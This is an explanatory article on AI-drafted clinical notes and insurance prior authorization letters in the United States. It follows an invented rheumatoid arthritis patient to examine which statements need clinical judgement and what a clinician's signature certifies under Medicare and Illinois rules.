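# Human sign-off and accountability for AI-drafted clinical and insurance documents

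## How AI drafts medical notes and insurance paperwork

AI-drafted clinical documents are medical and insurance texts that software writes and a clinician then approves. Clinicians are physicians, nurse practitioners and other licensed professionals who treat patients and sign their records. Until a clinician approves the text, it is an AI draft. American hospitals and medical practices use language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it, to draft visit notes, replies to patients' messages, requests for insurance approval and appeals of insurers' refusals.

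Authentication means signing a record entry to show who takes responsibility for it. Some documents also carry an attestation, a signed statement that something is true, for example that an entry is accurate. Both practices began before AI drafting software, when the signer had usually written or dictated the words.

Much of the insurance paperwork comes from prior authorization, a routine part of American health care. The clinic must get approval from the payer (the insurer or public programme that pays for care) before the payer will cover certain drugs and services. The payer assesses medical necessity, which means whether the patient's condition justifies the drug or service.

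### An invented patient and her documents

Joan Whitlock and her case are invented. She is 58 and learned fourteen months ago that she has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. For seven months she has taken methotrexate, the usual first drug. Her rheumatologist once raised the dose to 20 mg a week, but it made her vomit and she went back to 15. Her hands are still stiff for over an hour every morning. At today's visit the rheumatologist finds eight swollen joints and decides to prescribe adalimumab, a biologic (a protein drug made in living cells) that blocks an inflammatory signal. It costs far more than methotrexate, and Joan's payer requires prior authorization for it.

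Joan has agreed to the use of an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. The draft is accurate except that it leaves out the vomiting, which Joan mentioned during a story about her sister's wedding. The rheumatologist skims the draft, corrects the spelling of a drug and signs.

Software then uses the signed note to suggest code M05.79 for the diagnosis and another code for the complexity of the visit, which sets the price. In Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), the health care attorney Dan Silverboard reminds physicians that they personally attest to the accuracy of every billing code. The clinic's billing staff put the codes on a claim (the bill for the visit) and send it to the payer that week. The claim for the adalimumab has to wait for the authorization.

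For that, the clinic sends a request form listing the diagnosis, the drug, the dose and the treatments Joan has already tried. The clinic also sends a signed letter of medical necessity, which argues that she meets the payer's criteria. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated health care administration, describes how the payer reviews the request. A nurse compares it with clinical criteria and may approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. Joan's payer requires three months of methotrexate at the highest dose the patient can tolerate. Nothing in the file explains why she takes only 15 mg, so the payer's physician denies the request, a decision called the determination.

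The rheumatologist remembers the vomiting, adds it to the record and signs an appeal, which goes to an independent reviewer, who overturns the denial. If the reviewer had upheld it, the case could have gone to an outside review organization. Joan gets her drug seven weeks late because a note was missing one sentence about the vomiting.

| Document | Who or what drafts it | Who signs it | Who relies on it |
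|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Ambient scribe, with the rheumatologist's edits | Rheumatologist | Later clinicians, coders, the payer, sometimes a court |
| Diagnosis and billing codes | Software suggests, a coder or the rheumatologist confirms | No separate signature; the rheumatologist answers for them | Billing staff, the payer |
| Claim | Billing staff and their software | Goes out in the rheumatologist's name | The payer |
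| Prior authorization request | Clinic staff or authorization software | Rheumatologist, or staff acting for the rheumatologist | The payer's nurses and physicians |
| Letter of medical necessity | Language model, staff or the rheumatologist | Rheumatologist | The payer's nurses and physicians |
| Determination | The payer's reviewers | The payer | Joan, the clinic, the pharmacy |
| Appeal | Language model, staff or the rheumatologist | Rheumatologist | The independent reviewer, then the outside organization |

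The note is written first, and most later documents contain information copied from it. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Victoria Ekstrom (2026), a physician at Singapore General Hospital, writes that errors and omissions in notes spread into coding, the medicolegal record and handoffs between clinicians.

### How an ambient scribe writes a note

Most AI scribes work in stages, and each stage receives only the previous stage's output. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design.

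A speech recognition model first turns the recorded audio into words, and its mistakes tend to look like ordinary words. If it renders Joan's "fifteen" milligrams as "fifty", nothing in the transcript shows that the number is wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues consider such errors most consequential in dosages, because a recording has no packaging or label to check against.

The software next works out who said what, a step called diarization. The speaker labels separate what the patient reported from what the clinician observed, so swapping them turns a complaint into an examination finding, or the reverse. The task is harder when a relative answers for the patient, which is routine in Indian clinics. Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for its own use, identifies the speaker and language of each word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.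 It then sends the transcript, still in mixed languages, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

The language model follows plain-English instructions to write the note, typically under four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination findings and test results), assessment and plan. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a comparison of models on this task, includes one such prompt. Under it, the model must use only what the dialogue explicitly states, add no normal examination findings, keep any uncertainty the speakers expressed, and write that no information was provided where the dialogue gives none. The prompt is meant to prevent statements that nothing in the consultation or record supports, often called hallucinations. It also limits the assessment to what the clinician said aloud. Diagnosis requires clinical judgement, which means weighing a patient's facts with professional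 training, and the model should report the clinician's judgement without forming its own.

The model still has to discard small talk and bring together related remarks made minutes apart. In doing so, it can discard a remark that mattered, as it did with the mention of Joan's vomiting.

The draft then goes into the patient's record. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the setup at Stanford. Clinicians record on a phone app, and within minutes the draft fills four sections of the note: history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. Another section contains an attestation that the clinician notified the patient and reviewed the text.

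Clinicians also change how they speak when they use an AI scribe. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that they phrased remarks for the patient and the scribe at once. A scribe that works from sound cannot record that a patient has eight swollen joints unless someone says so aloud. The physicians also spent a fair amount of time tidying the drafts afterwards.

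Some newer systems skip the transcript and produce a structured note directly from audio. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind in *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio*, and report that they beat representative two-step systems. Skipping the transcript removes one place where errors arise, but it also removes the easiest thing to check a doubtful sentence against.

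### How software assembles an authorization request

Authorization software works from the patient's record instead of a conversation. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Panel* (2026) covers a March 2026 conference where Jeremy Friese, a physician who founded the authorization company Humata Health, outlined the process. Friese is a vendor, but the steps he described match what clinic staff do by hand.

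The software first checks whether the payer requires authorization. Friese said it can rule this out in about 40% of cases. If the payer does require authorization, the software finds the right policy, typically a PDF of 20 to 50 pages, and picks out the criteria. For Joan, these would include a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis and a sufficient trial of methotrexate. The software searches her record for matching evidence, such as the diagnosis code, the dates of her prescriptions and the rheumatologist's joint count. Then it fills in the form and submits it through one of dozens of payer websites or by fax.

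Matching is easy when a criterion names a laboratory value. Michael Chernew, a professor of health policy at Harvard, told the same conference that it gets difficult when the criterion is essentially whether the patient is in significant pain, because the software must then interpret how a clinician would have answered that question.

A language model can write the accompanying letter from the same material. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) used a single standard prompt to generate letters for 29 kidney-disease scenarios with ChatGPT-5. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested three models and found that the letters gave accurate diagnoses, argued well for medical necessity and thoroughly documented the cheaper drugs already tried. The letters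 fell short on clerical details, with no billing codes, no stated length of authorization and thin follow-up plans. A clinician who checks only the medical content could sign such a letter without noticing that it is incomplete.

### The workload and the time saved

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveys physicians on prior authorization every year. *Prior auth reform* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that the latest survey, in December 2025, covered 1,000 practising physicians. On average, a practice completes 40 requests per physician per week, which take physicians and staff 13 hours, or roughly 20 minutes each. The previous year's figure was 39 requests, according to the AMA's *Fixing prior auth*. Two in five physicians employ staff who work only on prior authorization, and nearly a third say that payers often or always deny their requests. These are physicians' own estimates, and the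 AMA campaigns against prior authorization, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the burden is large even if they are too high.

Clinicians also have to write notes, which takes 2.3 hours for every eight hours of patient care, according to Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. AI scribes have spread quickly in response. *Take note* reports that 7,260 physicians at Kaiser Permanente used them in more than 2.5 million patient encounters over the 14 months to December 2024, and that 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) health system now use them. The scribes cost from nothing, for limited versions, to several hundred dollars per clinician per month.

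The time saved is smaller than this enthusiasm suggests. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Paul Lukac and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another received a scribe called Nabla, and a control group worked as usual. Over two months, the Nabla group cut its time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The DAX group's 1.7% reduction was not statistically significant. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, however, so the averages probably understate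 what a regular user gains.

A study by Rotenstein and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in April 2026, had a much larger sample but a weaker design. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom gained access to a scribe, and compared how the two groups' hours changed. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, a drop of about 10%, and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians with access saw about one extra patient every two weeks and billed an estimated $167 more a month each. Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. Clinicians at four of the five sites had opted in, so part of the effect may be due to adopters being keener or more overworked.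 Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the saved time went to other tasks, such as checking documentation for accuracy, but they did not measure this.

The results for burnout look better, but the evidence is weaker. Both scribe groups at UCLA scored nearly three points higher than the control group on a workplace wellbeing scale with a 40-point range, but these were secondary survey measures, and the physicians knew whether they had a scribe. A second randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave 66 practitioners a scribe called Abridge in three waves. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports about 20 minutes less note-writing per workday once extreme readings were excluded. Work exhaustion and disengagement fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to a summary by Consultant360,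 a medical news site.

The most striking figure, a fall in burnout from 52.6% to 30.7% at Mass General Brigham, is also the least reliable. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory* notes that no more than 30% of clinicians there answered the follow-up surveys, and that the hospital system has invested in Abridge. Clinicians can also overestimate the time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic, but according to the record system's logs, the heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes.

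The time savings are small, and an AI scribe saves time only if checking the draft is quicker than writing the note. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that correcting the drafts already feels like too much work, and that he fears managers will schedule more patients because of time savings he does not see. A clinician can always recover the time by checking less. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, doubts that anyone reads the fiftieth note attentively after 49 perfect ones. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. UCSF has no technical way to ensure that physicians read a note before signing it.

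Vendors nonetheless leave the signer to check the draft. Most scribe contracts broadly disclaim the vendor's liability and require the physician to sign off on all output, according to Medical Economics. At every step from Joan's note to her appeal, the arrangement depends on the assumption that a clinician's signature makes an AI draft safe to use.

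## Which statements need clinical judgement

The rheumatologist's signature on Joan's authorization request covers everything in it, from her member number to the claim that she needs adalimumab. A receptionist could check the member number in seconds, but checking the claim about adalimumab takes someone who can weigh the evidence as a rheumatologist would. One way to identify the parts that software can supply is to ask what a person would need in order to show that each statement is wrong.

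### Four kinds of statement

A copied statement repeats information from a source such as an insurance card, a prescription or a laboratory report. Anyone who can read can check the copy against the source. This check shows only that the two match, and the source may itself be wrong, for example if the laboratory mixed up two blood samples.

A computed statement follows from its inputs by a written rule, so two people who apply the rule correctly to the same inputs must get the same answer. Joan's age, for example, follows from her date of birth and today's date. Checking a computed statement means redoing the calculation and then checking each input.

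An observed statement reports what someone present saw, heard or felt. The rheumatologist pressed on Joan's joints and counted eight swollen ones. Feeling the swelling takes training, but even a trained person could not have made that count without being in the room. A recording can confirm what Joan said about her stiffness, but not how many of her joints were swollen.

A judged statement is a conclusion that requires clinical judgement. Two competent clinicians could disagree about it even with the same facts, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by checking a document. To challenge it, another clinician has to weigh the facts again.

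Whether a statement needs clinical judgement depends on what it claims, not on its topic. Choosing 40 mg of adalimumab took judgement, but a clerk can check the statement "the rheumatologist prescribed 40 mg" because it is copied from the record. Similarly, "methotrexate failed" is a judgement, while "the rheumatologist wrote that methotrexate failed" is copied.

### Joan's request, line by line

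| Line in the request | Kind | What would show it to be wrong | What software needs in order to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member number | Copied | Her insurance card | Access to her insurance details |
| Adalimumab 40 mg every two weeks | Copied | The prescription | Access to the prescription |
| On methotrexate for seven months | Computed from copied dates | The prescription dates and a calendar | Access to her prescriptions |
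| "Failed methotrexate" | Judged | A clinician's review of her doses, side effects and joints | The rheumatologist's stated reason |
| Disease activity score of 23 | Computed from observed and judged inputs | Redoing the sum, then questioning the inputs | The joint counts and both ratings |
| Negative tuberculosis test | Copied | The laboratory report | Access to the report |
| Eight swollen joints | Observed | The rheumatologist's memory, or a second examination soon afterwards | The count, spoken or typed |
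| Diagnosis code M05.79 | Computed from a judged diagnosis | The code book for the code, a clinician for the diagnosis | The diagnosis in enough detail |
| Adalimumab is medically necessary | Judged | A clinician's review of the whole case | The rheumatologist's reasons and the payer's criteria |
| Left out: vomiting at 20 mg of methotrexate | Judged | Comparing the request with the visit | Knowledge that the vomiting matters |

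Four of these lines (the member number, the adalimumab dose, the time on methotrexate and the tuberculosis test) require only access to records. The other six depend on something a clinician saw or decided.

The disease activity score looks like pure arithmetic. One common version, the Clinical Disease Activity Index, is a sum:

score = swollen joints + tender joints + patient's rating + clinician's rating

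The joint counts cover 28 joints, and each rating of disease activity runs from 0 to 10. Suppose Joan has eight swollen joints and six tender ones. She rates her disease activity at 5, and her rheumatologist rates it at 4, so her score is 8 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 23. Scores above 22 count as high disease activity, so a rating of 3 from the rheumatologist would have put her in the moderate band, at 22. Software can add these numbers correctly and still present the rheumatologist's judgement as if it were a measurement.

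The diagnosis code also depends on clinical judgement. M05.79 stands for rheumatoid arthritis with rheumatoid factor, an antibody, at multiple sites and without involvement of other organs. Once the note contains those details, the code can be looked up, but a clinician must first decide whether Joan has rheumatoid arthritis and whether it has affected her lungs.

### What "failed" can mean

"Failed methotrexate" can mean that the drug did not control the disease, that it caused side effects the patient could not bear, or that the patient missed too many doses to tell whether it works. Joan's history combines poor control with side effects. When a patient misses doses, her prescription record may look the same whether she forgot her tablets or skipped them because they made her sick. If she forgot them, she has not yet had a proper trial under a rule like the one Joan's payer uses, but if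 they made her sick, the missed doses are evidence that she could not tolerate the drug.

The usual reason for stopping a drug varies by drug, so software could not rely on the same guess for all of them. *Therapeutic Maintenance Level of Methotrexate in Rheumatoid Arthritis* covers 224 patients in Morocco's registry of biologic treatment. Of 88 interruptions of methotrexate, 66 were due to side effects and 12 to lack of effect. In *Extracting TNFi switching reasons and trajectories from real-world data*, Miao, Binvignat and colleagues (2025) found that lack of effect was the main reason for switching between adalimumab and related drugs. They used the language model GPT-4 to extract reasons from the notes of UCSF patients who had switched. Among the reasons it found, lack of effect accounted for 57%, side effects for 13.5% and insurance or cost for 11%.

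GPT-4 found no reason in 59% of the notes. It probably missed some, because its answers didn't always match a physician's labels on the 146 notes that Miao and colleagues used to test it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.83 for the reason and 0.75 for which drug the patient had stopped, which seems like an easier question. Newer models may do better, but they can't extract a reason that the clinician didn't record.

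A more precise draft would replace "failed" with the facts behind it: Joan started methotrexate in March, vomited at 20 mg a week, went back to 15 mg, and had eight swollen joints after seven months. A payer's nurse can check each of these facts against the record. Clinical judgement is then needed only to say that the methotrexate caused the vomiting and that Joan's disease is active enough to need another drug.

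"Medically necessary" also has two meanings, and a drug can be necessary in one sense but not the other. It can mean that Joan meets her payer's written criteria, which is partly a matter of counting months and reading test results, or that a good rheumatologist would want her to have the drug.

### Observations nobody made and facts nobody included

An AI scribe can turn ordinary conversation into a clinical finding. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried a scribe with actors playing patients (*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*). One had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked this translation into clinical language, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that the phrase may suggest a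 more specific assessment than the one that took place.

Another psychiatrist found that the scribe had recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. Describing a patient's mood requires both observation and judgement, so it takes someone who is present and trained. The scribe had no clinician's statement to copy. More usefully, the same software marked parts of the assessment as "not done", including the patient's forensic history (any past involvement with the law). This is safer than guessing because the clinician can see what is missing.

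Omissions are harder to classify because there is no sentence to check. Choosing which facts to include is a judgement, even when every fact is copied. Every line in Joan's original request could be true, and the request would still mislead the payer if it left out the vomiting. If she had also missed three weeks of tablets on holiday, a clinician would need to judge whether that could explain her swollen joints before deciding whether it belongs in the letter. Ekstrom lists omission and silent restructuring among the ways an AI draft can fail, and distinguishes both from an incorrect alert, which is at least visible on the screen.

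### What three models did with 45 cases

Awan and Raza's March 2026 study shows how much depends on the information the software receives. They invented 45 cases, nine each in rheumatology, psychiatry, oncology, cardiology and orthopaedics, and had them reviewed for clinical realism. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one letter per case, 135 in all. The prompt included the diagnosis and its code, the treatment and dose, the insurance plan, and the full history of earlier treatments and their outcomes. It left out the payer's likely reason for refusing, to test whether the models could predict it.

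An automated system scored each letter from 0 to 2 on six criteria: clinical accuracy, the argument for medical necessity, the record of earlier treatments, anticipation of the payer's objection, completeness and professional tone. Claude averaged 11.98 out of 12, Gemini 11.82 and GPT-4o 11.69. The models differed most in anticipating objections. In 16 cases, the payer required the patient to try other treatments first. Claude earned full marks for addressing that requirement in 15 of them, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in eight.

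A separate count looked for details that payers often want and the six criteria did not cover:

| Letters containing the detail, out of 45 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code for the treatment | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Requested length of authorization | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Place of treatment | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |

In Awan and Raza's test, the prompt contained the clinical facts, including the judgement that earlier treatments had failed, so the "clinical accuracy" score mostly measured copying. The listed inputs did not include billing codes for the treatments, so the models had to recall them or leave them out. This design explains the results more simply than Awan and Raza's suggestion that language models learn from plenty of medical writing and very little payer paperwork. The results provide little evidence about whether a model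 can decide that a treatment failed, because someone had already made that judgement in every case.

The scoring also favoured the models. A line-by-line audit made 62 corrections, all upwards, and did not systematically check for scores that were too high. Awan and Raza report no invented clinical content in the 135 letters, but they checked only five in detail by hand. They warn that a model working from incomplete records would probably make more factual errors.

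Even so, the study suggests that paperwork can also be difficult for AI. A billing code takes no clinical judgement, but the software needs the right code list, and a payer's rule is easy to apply only with the current version. *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), which summarizes a discussion at the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), identifies variation between payers' medical policies as a limit on what AI can do. All three models in the study lost marks on the same four cases, including a new heart drug and a knee injection. In each case, the payer's criteria were recent, varied between payers or left the payer a lot of discretion. Where the payer has discretion, its reviewer makes a judgement that software cannot reliably predict by copying existing text.

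When software has both the record and the rule, it may not need a language model. *Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026) describes a pilot by Surescripts, an electronic prescribing company, of software that pulls data from patients' records and matches it to payers' criteria. The company reports that approvals took 18 seconds, denials fell by 11%, and the share of requests that prescribers abandoned fell from 22% to 4%.

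### Duke's authorization assistant

Duke University's health system in North Carolina built a tool that uses both the payer's criteria and the patient's record. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes separate versions for individual drugs, starting with Ocrevus for multiple sclerosis, Botox for migraine, and the cancer drugs Pluvicto and Darzalex Faspro. A staff member enters the patient's record number, and a language model compares the record with each criterion. If the patient meets them all, the tool lists the records to attach and drafts a cover letter. If not, it displays a message to stop and shows which criteria the patient did and did not meet.

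The team tested the tool on past cases for which they had already recorded the right answers. *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant* (Dutta, 2026) reports that the tool got everything right in 30 Ocrevus cases with 12 criteria each, and scored 99% on 31 Botox cases with 14 criteria each. Including a third drug, Pluvicto, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation counts seven errors in 970 criteria and a correct overall answer in all 83 cases.

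These are good results, but they came partly from tuning. When the model's answer differed from the recorded one, the team refined the prompt, added source data where needed, and tested the case again. A fairer test would use new cases. Even if all 83 cases had been new, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6% (a standard approximation divides three by the number of cases). The Ocrevus version went live in January 2026 and the Botox version in February. Duke is measuring staff time, denials and the speed of appeals, but the report gives no results for these.

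A second Duke tool checks orthopaedic surgeons' signed notes against ten criteria that insurers commonly apply. Five surgeons reviewed its 1,000 answers on 100 surgical plans and found 99.8% accurate. The report says the tool is "not meant to make treatment decisions" and only evaluates how the surgeon documented them. A scheduler or a clinician can then improve the note before it goes to the insurer. A scheduler can safely add a missing date from the record. But if the note omits whether physiotherapy helped, the answer has to come from the patient or a clinician who followed the treatment. Someone in a hurry may write a plausible sentence instead.

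### Can drafting be separated from judging?

Tools like Duke's assume that software can write while clinicians judge. Awan and Raza describe the same division of labour: the model produces the narrative, and the physician decides whether it represents the patient accurately. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every statement in a clinical document is copied, computed, observed or judged.
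2. Software can supply copied and computed statements, and people can measure its accuracy against the sources.
3. Once a clinician has stated an observation or a judgement, software that reports it is only copying.
4. Selecting, ordering and wording the statements adds no further judgement.
5. Software can therefore draft the whole document while the clinician does all the judging.

Sorting the statements this way mostly works if someone first splits up compound ones, such as the disease activity score. Duke's results support the claim about copying and computing, at least for a few drugs whose criteria the team had studied closely.

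The software can also report a clinician's conclusions when she has stated them. But if the rheumatologist never says why Joan takes only 15 mg, the software can leave a gap or make up a reason. Many of the notes that Miao and colleagues studied appear to have such gaps.

Choosing which facts to include takes judgement, as Joan's vomiting shows. Software can draft most of the sentences in her request without judging anything, but choosing among the facts of her case means deciding which ones matter. Someone who knows the case has to make that choice or check it, and checking it requires information from outside the draft.

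### Writing the note as a way of thinking

The argument also assumes that the clinician has finished judging before the draft appears. Many clinicians say they work out what they think by writing. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* reports one clinician's comment that, while writing the note, she still sometimes has an insight about a patient that she did not have in the room. If so, a scribe that writes the assessment may record a conclusion that she would have revised while writing it herself.

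Chen, Leung and Bajra develop this objection in their June 2026 editorial, *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*. They give the note four aims: to remind the clinician of her reasoning, to inform colleagues, to serve as a legal and billing record, and to educate the patient. They argue that templates and copy-and-paste already took over some of the writing, but that AI can also take over the thinking. They worry most about trainees, who may never develop skills that they hand to software too early, a problem that educators call "never-skilling". American medical schools have reason to take this seriously, because documenting a patient encounter is one of 13 core activities that new residents should be able to perform, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*.

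The evidence of harm is limited. *AI Scribes*, a February 2026 article, cites a study in which experts rated most AI drafts of pre-anaesthesia assessments positively but judged that about one in six would negatively affect clinical decisions. That share is worrying, but it is based on expert opinion of the drafts rather than patient outcomes.

Defenders of scribes reply that a clinician who is not typing can think better during the visit. Family physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* said that a scribe took away much of the mental effort of juggling tasks, so they could look up a patient's history while the patient was still talking. A psychiatrist in Dubai using a scribe had time to ask about past trauma. One of the actors playing patients there picked at her dress as part of her role, and she said that psychiatrists using the scribe noticed it immediately,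 while those who were typing took longer. These are impressions from small studies, none of which measured whether the clinicians reached better diagnoses.

Both sides could be right, because a scribe may improve a clinician's thinking during the visit but weaken it afterwards. The objection also applies to some lines much more than others. Copying a member number gives no insight into rheumatoid arthritis, but explaining why methotrexate failed might remind the rheumatologist of the vomiting.

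*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* proposes a compromise that fits this difference. The scribe would prompt the physician to confirm or refine key assessments instead of filling them in automatically. In Joan's case, the software would complete the dates and the test result, then ask the rheumatologist why methotrexate had failed. The physician would lose a little of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

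### Illinois draws a line in law

Illinois has tried to write a similar division into law for therapists. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. According to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a news release from the state's professional regulator, IDFPR, the Act bars AI from therapeutic decision-making but allows it in support work.

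The Act classifies that work by task. "Administrative support" includes scheduling, processing insurance claims and drafting messages about logistics. "Supplementary support" includes preparing client records and therapy notes. A therapist may use AI for both if she keeps full responsibility for what it produces. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must consent.

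The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate treatment plans and recommendations only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. An amendment removed physicians from the bill's definition of a licensed professional before it passed, so these rules on using AI don't apply even to psychiatrists.

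A rule that classifies whole tasks is easier to follow than one that classifies individual sentences, because a therapist knows whether she is handling a claim or a treatment plan. But a task's category does not show whether the document contains clinical judgement. Insurance claims count as administrative even though they include a diagnosis, and therapy notes, which count as supplementary, may contain the therapist's view of how the client is doing. The Act expressly requires review and approval for treatment plans and recommendations, but not for the rest of the note.

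The Act's ban on detecting emotions comes closest to distinguishing between individual statements. An AI scribe that writes "client appeared anxious" because the therapist said so aloud is copying. If it infers anxiety from the client's voice, it is arguably detecting an emotion, which the Act forbids even if the therapist later approves the sentence. The two notes could be identical, and the therapist could tell them apart only by remembering what she had said.

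## What a clinician's signature certifies

The therapist in Illinois signs her note the same way whether she remembers the session clearly or hardly at all. Her signature shows that she accepted the text. Depending on whose rules apply, it may also show that she read the text or that the text is true.

### Four assertions in one signature

Someone who opens Joan's signed visit note could take the rheumatologist's signature to assert any of four things:

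- identity: the rheumatologist, and nobody else, signed the note
- reading: the rheumatologist read the text before signing it
- truth: the text is correct and leaves out nothing important
- need: Joan's condition justified the care

In Joan's case, the first and last are true, because the rheumatologist did sign and Joan did need adalimumab. But the rheumatologist only skimmed the draft, which left out the vomiting. A clinician can also sign an accurate note without reading it, or read every word and miss a mistake.

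Each assertion a clinician makes by signing needs different evidence. A login record can show who signed. Comparing the note with the visit can show whether it is true, and another clinician can judge whether the care was needed. But the signed note itself does not show whether the signer read it.

A doctor who opens Joan's note next year to find out how much methotrexate she can tolerate needs the note to be right. A signature that only shows who takes responsibility doesn't help that doctor. It is enough to settle who pays when something goes wrong, roughly as with contracts, where people who sign without reading are generally bound anyway.

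### How Medicare defines a signature

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), publishes detailed rules on signatures. Joan is too young to qualify for Medicare by age, but private payers borrow these rules. The insurer Humana cites the Medicare manual in its signature policy, and its auditors disregard documents with missing or illegible signatures.

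CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". "Knowledge" suggests that the signer has read the document, but "obligation" could also describe taking responsibility for it unread. Because the definition joins the four words with "or", a signature can meet it even if the signer hasn't read the document.

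Some CMS coverage rules require a signature for a particular service, and reviewers may also need one when they doubt that a record is genuine. If no rule requires a signature and the author is clear, the reviewer must disregard its absence and continue the review. In an example from CMS, an undated physician's note appears on a page between two entries dated 4 October, and the reviewer should conclude that the visit took place that day. These policies cover prior authorization as well as ordinary claim reviews, and they mostly concern who provided the care and when.

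CMS (2013) required the author to authenticate the services provided or ordered. The 2024 version puts more emphasis on identity, requiring instead that reviewers be able to identify the people responsible for the patient's care. That wording suits AI drafts better, because a clinician can be responsible for a note without being its author in the ordinary sense.

The private contractors that review Medicare claims treat a signature as certifying much more. According to CGS Administrators' *CERT Signature Errors on the Rise* (2025), a signature is meant to show that the clinician has accurately and fully documented, reviewed and authenticated the services. It also confirms that the clinician certifies their medical necessity, so it covers all four assertions.

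The contractor's account may be overstated. ICD10monitor's *A Signature Argument* argues that Medicare's payment rules contained almost no signature requirement until CMS added a provision on reviewing other people's notes. On this view, inspectors can cite a hospital for unsigned charts, but a missing signature doesn't by itself oblige a physician to refund the payment. CMS's manual supports part of this argument by distinguishing the conditions for participating in Medicare from the conditions for payment.

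### When someone else wrote the text

Clinicians signed notes written by other people long before AI scribes. Some employ human scribes, who sit in on visits and write the notes. CMS does not ask the scribe to sign. By signing, the clinician affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided". CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a fact sheet for clinicians, adds that clinicians don't have to record who transcribed an entry.

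"Adequately" is a modest standard. Joan's note records her stiffness, her swollen joints and the new prescription. A reviewer could reasonably find that it adequately documents the visit, even though it omits the fact her authorization will depend on.

The rules for medical students' notes come closer to requiring the physician to read them. A physician who relies on a student's note for billing must "review and verify" it. CMS's *2020 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* traces this policy to February 2018, when CMS stopped making teaching physicians rewrite students' notes. The physician must still examine the patient and make the medical decisions in person, according to rules quoted in the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine's guide *Student Documentation in EHRs*. CMS later extended "review and verify" to notes by residents, nurses and other members of the medical team.

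The phrase in the rules is "review and verify (sign/date)", and the words in brackets make the signature the proof of the review. The American Medical Association's *Are physicians required to redocument non-physician entries in the patient record?* accordingly says that teaching physicians may verify a student's entries "with only a signature and date".

The change may still have led physicians to open more notes. The American Medical Association reports that when Stanford Children's Health let attending physicians use students' notes without rewriting them, the share of those notes they reviewed rose from 4% to 84%, though these figures don't measure how closely they read. Before the change, physicians had little reason to look at a note they would have to rewrite anyway.

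The repeated examination matters more than the signature because it gives the physician something to check the note against. Clinicians who use an ambient scribe can also check the note against what they saw and heard, since they were in the room. A clinician who signs an authorization letter assembled from several years of records may never have seen the events it describes.

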